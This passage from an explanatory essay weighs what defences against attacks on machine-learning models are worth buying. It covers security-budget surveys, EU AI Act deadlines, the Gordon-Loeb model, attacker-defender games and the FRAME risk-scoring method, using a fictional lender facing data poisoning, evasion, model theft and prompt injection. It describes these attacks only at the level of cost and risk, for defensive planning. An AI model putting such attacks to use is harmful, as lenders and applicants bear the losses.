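Total security budgets are growing, though surveys give different rates. A BCG survey of about 300 security chiefs in March 2026 put growth in 2025 at 12%, well above the 7% expected. The *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) by ISG, a technology research and advisory firm, gives an average increase of 5% for 2026, and 58% of its respondents called their budgets insufficient for AI-related risks. They may be right, but few heads of department say they have enough money, so their answers are limited evidence of a shortfall.

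Some of the money for AI may come from the budgets for other defences. THE Journal's *AI Security Spend Surges While Traditional Security Budgets Shrink* (2025), an article about an earlier Thales study, warned that companies could neglect their existing systems in favour of less mature AI services. A firm could, for example, protect its model well against poisoning but leave its customer database open to anyone with a stolen password.

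### What the money buys

More companies now check AI tools before using them. The World Economic Forum found that 64% had a process for this in 2026, up from 37% in 2025. The 64% consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that check them only once. A single check soon goes out of date if the supplier keeps changing the model. The question was about AI tools in general, so a firm could answer yes after reading a chatbot supplier's privacy terms, even if it had never tested its own scoring model for a backdoor.

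Defences specific to AI are much rarer. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), the slides from the March survey, reports that the median organisation had just one such security control. In BCG's summary, 41% had formal policies for governing AI, 23% monitored or logged what their AI agents did, and fewer than 20% had tools to detect prompt injection. Meanwhile, more than half of the security chiefs planned to spend more on cloud security, data security and information about threats.

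The figures for individual controls come from only 70 people, so the 23% who monitored agents were about 16 respondents. The order is still plausible, because a policy is the cheapest item on the list and also helps satisfy auditors and regulators. The most common purchases fit a fear of data breaches better than a fear of poisoned or stolen models, but a firm could buy data security for many other reasons, so we cannot infer the fear from the purchase.

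BCG also compared 18 respondents who had at least seven controls with 26 who had three or fewer. The group with more controls was less likely to report serious effects from data leaks and from attacks on AI vulnerabilities. Grosse and colleagues found more mitigations where there had been more attacks. The two findings seem to conflict, but both could be true if attacks lead firms to add defences and the defences then limit the damage. With groups this small, the difference BCG found could also be due to chance.

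### Regulation, customers and insurers

Regulation can make a company pay for a defence against a harm it does not fear. When poisoned data leads the lender to refuse good borrowers from one district, most of the harm falls on the applicants, so the lender may see little reason to prevent it. The EU's AI Act gives the lender a reason if it scores people in the EU. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems need an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality that suit the system's risks. A firm may be able to meet part of this requirement with controls around the model, such as restricting who can change the data, instead of altering the model.

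The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed it. *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists systems that control access to essential services among the stand-alone ones. These include credit scoring, so the lender has until December 2027.

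The delay was partly meant to give companies time to see the technical standards that turn the law into practical steps, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Without them, a firm would have to guess how much testing is enough. The law can still affect spending before it applies. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) tells the law firm's clients to plan budgets, testing and documentation well in advance. Some companies will have done so, while others have probably used the delay to put off the cost.

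BCG attributes the growth in security spending to AI and to growing compliance requirements. That seems likely, but its published results include no question that separates the two. Firms also comply partly because they fear financial loss, since breaking the rules can lead to a fine. People with the same worry may therefore give different answers when asked whether "risk" or "regulation" drives spending.

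In the World Economic Forum's survey, geopolitics was the most common influence on how organisations deal with cyber risk in general. It does not always lead them to spend more. Of the organisations based in North America, 12% said they had cut their security budgets because of geopolitical instability.

Mink and colleagues found little sign that customers force companies to spend on defence by refusing to buy without proof of security. Participants said that clients were unlikely to know or care about attacks on models, and a defence contractor's team had to explain the danger to its own data suppliers. Customers can have this effect, however, since one participant had taken privacy courses specifically to convince big clients. At the time, the researchers knew of no equivalent certificate for adversarial machine learning, so a client who cared would have had no standard proof to ask for.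 The rise in checks on AI tools suggests that suppliers now face more questions, although the World Economic Forum does not say how many sales depend on the answers.

Insurers can have a similar influence by refusing cover, or charging more for it, unless a firm takes certain precautions. There is very little evidence on whether this happens for attacks on models. Of the 70 people who answered BCG's question about controls, no more than 10% had insurance for AI agents, and 41% said it did not apply to them. BCG did not ask what the insurers required. Insurance could even reduce spending on defence, because a lender that expects its insurer to pay for a fraudulent loan has less reason to prevent one.

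## How much defence is worth paying for?

A defence is worth buying if it removes more expected loss than it costs, counting both its price and any accuracy the model gives up. Over a year, that means:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C + A

Here p₀ is the probability of a successful attack without the defence, p₁ is the probability with it, L is the loss from an attack, C is the price of the defence, and A is the cost of the lost accuracy. In their 2023 paper, Grosse and colleagues use a simpler rule, under which firms apply a defence only if implementing it costs less than the loss from the attack multiplied by the attack's probability. This rule leaves out A and compares the price with the whole expected loss, although a defence usually removes only part of that loss.

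Suppose poisoned data would cost the fictional lender $2 million, as in the earlier example of 500 extra bad loans. A training method that limits how much any one broker's records influence the model would cut the yearly chance of a successful attack from 5% to 2%, which saves $60,000 a year. The method costs $40,000 a year to run. It also makes the model wrongly refuse 100 good customers, mostly people who want small loans, who would have brought in $400 each. This lost business adds another $40,000, so the defence costs $80,000 in total, which is more than the $60,000 it saves.

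If the method instead cut the probability from 10% to 4%, it would save $120,000, which is more than its $80,000 cost. It removes 60% of the risk in both cases, so it breaks even when 0.6 × p₀ × $2 million = $80,000, which gives a starting probability, p₀, of about 6.7%.

The lender can't tell from its own records whether the yearly probability of an attack is above or below 6.7%. The chance of going ten years without an attack is 60% if the yearly probability is 5%, and 35% if it is 10%. Ten years without a recorded attack is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure, and only if the lender would have noticed an attack. The other numbers are doubtful too. In *Structured but Fragile*, a study of how well language models choose security controls, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) note that accurate estimates of attackers' capability, the effectiveness of controls and the potential loss are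 often unavailable.

Working out the break-even probability first still helps. Without an exact estimate of the yearly risk, most firms can reject a defence that pays for itself only when that risk is above 50%, and many can accept one that pays for itself at 0.1%. The lender's break-even point is 6.7%, where reasonable people could disagree about whether the defence is worth buying.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

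The break-even rule works for a single defence that a firm either buys or doesn't. Often, though, a firm can choose how much security to buy. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) worked out how much it should buy.

In their model, t is the probability that someone attacks, v is the probability that the attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more, and λ is the loss if it does. The expected loss before any new spending is therefore t × v × λ. The firm then spends an extra amount z, which lowers the attack's chance of success from v to S(z, v). Its net gain is:

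net gain = [v − S(z, v)] × tλ − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on defence lowers the risk by less than the dollar before it. A firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

They tried two families of functions for S:

- S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β
- S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1)

The constants α (above 0) and β (at least 1) describe how much protection the money buys. For both families, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss, and it is often much less. In the first family with β = 1, the maximum is 25%.

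For example, if the lender has a 10% chance of losing $2 million, its expected loss is $200,000, and 37% of that is about $73,600. Suppose its defences follow the first family, with β = 1, and the first $50,000 halves the risk:

| Yearly spending | Remaining expected loss | Loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $50,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| $100,000 | $66,700 | $133,300 | $33,300 |
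| $150,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| $200,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 | −$40,000 |

The best amount to spend is $50,000, but the lender would have to spend more than $150,000 to be worse off than with no defence. The 37% ceiling applies to the best amount, not the break-even point. A lender that spends $100,000, half its expected loss, has overspent but is still better off than with no defence. The training method in the 10% case costs $80,000 in total, or 40% of the expected loss, and the lender should still buy it if the only alternative is no defence.

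Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable system should not always get the most money. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, gives the example of a manufacturer with several databases that would each cost $100 million to lose. One with a 20% chance of a breach gets $4 million of protection, while one with an 80% chance gets only $3 million. The example assumes that the first few million dollars remove nearly all the risk to the more vulnerable database, so further spending on it achieves little.

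Under the second family of functions, some systems are too vulnerable to be worth protecting. In one numerical example, Gordon and Loeb calculate that a firm should spend nothing if v is above about 70%. A model that runs on customers' own devices may be one such system, because anyone who wants to copy it already has it.

#### Where the 37% ceiling fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every function that meets their conditions. In 2006, Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. He used a function in which a firm can remove a threat completely by spending a fixed amount b:

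S(z, v) = v × (1 − z/b)^k for z below b, and 0 after that

As k gets close to 2, the best spending can approach 50% of the expected loss. Willemson explained how to adjust the function to meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions without changing this result. Dropping one condition about how smooth the function is could let the best spending approach 100%. He mentions that Hausken had already found cases where the best spending exceeds 37%, but with functions further from the original model.

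*Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) says that a later proof by the mathematician Baryshnikov shows the ceiling holds in full generality, which can't be right given these counterexamples. *Investing in Cybersecurity* makes the more careful claim that mathematicians have extended the result to a large array of functions. Roughly, the ceiling holds if each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before.

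That condition can easily fail. Suppose the lender expects to lose $200,000 from poisoning and buys records from five brokers, each responsible for a fifth of that loss. Vetting a broker costs $30,000 and removes its share of the risk, cutting the expected loss by $40,000, so the lender should vet all five, for $150,000 or 75% of its original expected loss. The first check removes a fifth of the risk, while the last removes all the risk that remains. This is an ordinary way to buy security, but it violates Gordon and Loeb's assumption of diminishing returns.

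#### Assumptions that do not fit attacks on models

Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm already has some security staff and systems, so that new spending has no fixed costs. A firm with no one responsible for defending its models may get no protection until it spends enough to hire a specialist.

The Gordon-Loeb model covers one period and one threat, with a fixed loss. But poisoning costs the lender more the longer it goes unnoticed, and an evasion trick that works once will probably be used again. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) allows attacks to come in clusters, which seems more realistic for fraud because fraudsters share tricks.

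Gordon and Loeb's model also leaves out lost accuracy. The lender could add that loss to z, but each tightening of the defence may turn away more good customers, so the true cost of security can rise faster than the lender's spending on it. Gordon and Loeb also assume that the firm is indifferent to risk and that no loss is catastrophic. A small lender that would be bankrupted by a $2 million loss has good reason to spend more than their model suggests.

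Perhaps the hardest problem is that nobody knows the shape of S for a real defence. Willemson sees no reason to assume that either of Gordon and Loeb's families of functions describes any actual case. For attacks on models, S may also change over time. Grosse and colleagues describe defences against backdoors and model stealing as part of an arms race, in which researchers break one defence and others propose the next. A defence that halves the risk this year may reduce it much less once attackers have studied it.

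### When attackers respond

In the Gordon-Loeb model, spending makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't affect whether anyone tries. Real attackers may give up, try harder or switch to another kind of attack. Suppose the lender's training method cuts the risk of poisoning by six percentage points, but half of the fraudsters it stops turn to evasion and do just as much damage. The method then saves $60,000 instead of $120,000, which is less than it costs.

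In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) added an attacker who chooses how much effort to make after seeing the defence. They found that the spending level given by the Gordon-Loeb model is too low over broad ranges of vulnerability. In some cases, a rational defender might spend up to the entire potential loss, which for the lender would be $2 million instead of $73,600. The best amount to spend can also drop from the entire potential loss to nothing after a small change in vulnerability, which is a problem for a firm that can only guess how vulnerable it is.

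*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) applies the same approach to AI systems. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice and the other sees it before responding. Here the defender moves first and pays for testing, which finds weaknesses before an attacker does, and repair, which closes them after a successful attack. The attacker then decides how hard to search for weaknesses. If the attacker finds one first, the system stays compromised until the defender repairs it.

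The chance of a compromise depends on who searches faster:

chance of compromise = attacker's search rate / (attacker's search rate + defender's search rate)

Faster repair also discourages attackers, because it leaves them less time to profit. The attacker gives up entirely when:

defender's search rate × repair rate ≥ gain per unit of time × search productivity / cost of search effort

In Majumdar and Chavan's standard example, the right-hand side is 4, and both of the defender's rates start at 1. Doubling both rates deters the attacker, but tripling the search rate alone does not.

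They then made attacks eight times cheaper and compared two plans. If the defender could pay only for more testing, the system was compromised for an average of 0.79 time units per opportunity, and the total cost of defence and losses was 6.57. If the defender could also pay for faster repair, the average fell to 0.30 and the total cost to 4.10. The second plan put all the new money into repair. By their formulas, this lowers the chance of a compromise only from 79% to 73%, so most of the benefit comes from ending compromises sooner.

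The units are arbitrary, and Majumdar and Chavan chose the numbers for illustration without fitting them to real attacks. A simulation closely matched their formulas, but that only confirms the mathematics. The advice seems most useful for prompt injection, where the lender can keep testing its summarising assistant and block each trick it finds. The advice also assumes that the attacker can see how good the defence is. Repairing weaknesses within a day will not discourage an applicant who doesn't know that the lender does this.

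The attacker's response does not always justify more spending. When Majumdar and Chavan made attacks at least four times as expensive as in the standard example, the best choice was to spend nothing beyond the existing defences. The lender might raise the cost of attacks by making every applicant prove their identity, so that a fraudster could no longer test hundreds of applications cheaply. Majumdar and Chavan's model, however, treats the cost of attacking as fixed, so the defender cannot buy this kind of protection.

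### Scoring risks with FRAME

A firm that cannot estimate probabilities may still be able to rank its risks. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a largely automated way to do so. A language model adapts a questionnaire to the system, so that someone who knows the system can answer it without knowing adversarial machine learning. The questions cover how the system works, what a particular kind of attacker could do to it, and how serious the effects would be.

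For each attack on its list, FRAME multiplies the scores for the conditions the attack needs, such as the ability to change training data, and rescales the result to get a feasibility score. It then estimates the attack's success rate from published experiments on similar systems. The final score is roughly:

risk score = feasibility × success rate × impact × 10

The maximum is 10. The digital and physical versions of an attack can have separate feasibility scores and success rates, which the method combines into one likelihood. The published impact formula seems to contain a misprint, because it would give more serious effects a lower score, the opposite of what the text describes.

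Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real systems, including an email malware detector, a satellite communications system and a model that ranks product reviews on a shopping site. For the review-ranking model, they considered an attacker posing as a buyer. Evasion scored highest, at 5.98, compared with 2.85 for attacks that slow the system down and 2.68 for model stealing. The system's owners agreed that evasion was the top threat, since manipulated reviews could mislead buyers and damage the site's reputation. Three experts in adversarial machine learning rated the accuracy of the results at 9 out of 10 on average across the six systems.

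This evidence is weaker than it seems. The experts saw FRAME's ranking before they judged it and agreed on their answers as a group, so they may have accepted a plausible list that they would not have written themselves. A better test would have them rank the attacks before seeing FRAME's ranking. Nobody compared the scores with later attacks or losses. The success rates also come from academic experiments, which often assume the attacker has more access than real systems allow.

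The scores cannot replace the probabilities in the break-even rule. A score of 6 does not mean twice the expected loss of a score of 3, and neither can be converted into dollars. FRAME also leaves out what a defence costs and how it affects the model's performance.

Shapira and colleagues showed how a defence could change the ranking. They considered retraining the review model on crafted inputs, which would reduce the success rate of evasion to 30%, so they multiplied evasion's risk score by 0.3 to get 1.80. But the original score already included the old success rate. If evasion had worked 60% of the time before, its risk should have halved instead of falling by 70%. The method therefore makes this defence look better than it is. FRAME is more useful for deciding which attacks to examine first than for deciding how much to spend on defence.

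### Why each harm needs its own calculation

The loss in the break-even rule is a single number, but some harms continue after the attack ends and others can be undone. People outside the firm may also bear part of the loss.

The lender can close the account that copied its scoring model, and perhaps win damages, but it can't take back the copy. Fast repair is therefore worth much less here than in Majumdar and Chavan's model, where the loss stops growing once the defender has closed the weakness. The lender should put more of its money into preventing or delaying the theft. In the earlier example, a copy cost the lender $1 million because it halved the scoring model's extra profit for two years. If limits on queries delay the copy by one year, the loss is only $500,000. Leaked customer records can't be taken back either, and many stay sensitive for much longer than a scoring model stays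 valuable.

A wrong decision can sometimes be reversed. The lender can offer a loan to someone it wrongly refused, if that person has not gone elsewhere, but it will rarely recover money from a fraudster. It can also stop further wrong decisions by going back to an older model. Suppose the lender spends $40,000 a year to test its model regularly on records that no broker supplied, and these tests would catch the poisoning after three months instead of a year. If the bad loans are spread evenly over the year, the loss falls from $2 million to $500,000. With a 5% chance of an attack, that saves an average of $75,000 a year. The tests are therefore worth their cost at this probability, while the training method was not. They don't make an attack less likely, but they also don't cause the lender to refuse good customers.

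Bias falls partly on outsiders. When poisoned data made the lender refuse 1,500 good borrowers from one district, it lost $750,000 in profit. Suppose each of those people also lost $1,000, for instance by paying more for a loan elsewhere, which adds $1.5 million. The lender could compare approval rates between districts before it used each new model. If this cost $60,000 a year and cut the probability of the harm from 10% to 4%, the results would be:

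| Whose losses count | Loss from an attack | Yearly saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's only | $750,000 | $45,000 | −$15,000 |
| The lender's and the applicants' | $2.25 million | $135,000 | $75,000 |

A lender that counts only its own losses will not pay for the comparison, even though the comparison would prevent more harm than it costs. Economists call losses that fall on outsiders externalities. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015) adds them to the Gordon-Loeb model. Under the model's assumptions, the best level of spending for society exceeds the best level for the firm by at most 37% of outsiders' expected loss. Here that loss is $150,000 a year, so the gap between the two spending levels would be at most about $55,000.

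Counting losses to people outside the business can also be a reason not to buy a defence. If the 100 good customers whom the lender turned away because of the training method also lost $1,000 each, the method would cost another $100,000 a year. It would then do more harm than good even in the 10% case, where it looked worthwhile to the lender.

Compensation or fines can make the lender take the applicants' losses into account. The comparison of districts would break even if the lender expected to pay an extra $250,000 in compensation after an attack, only a sixth of what the applicants lose.
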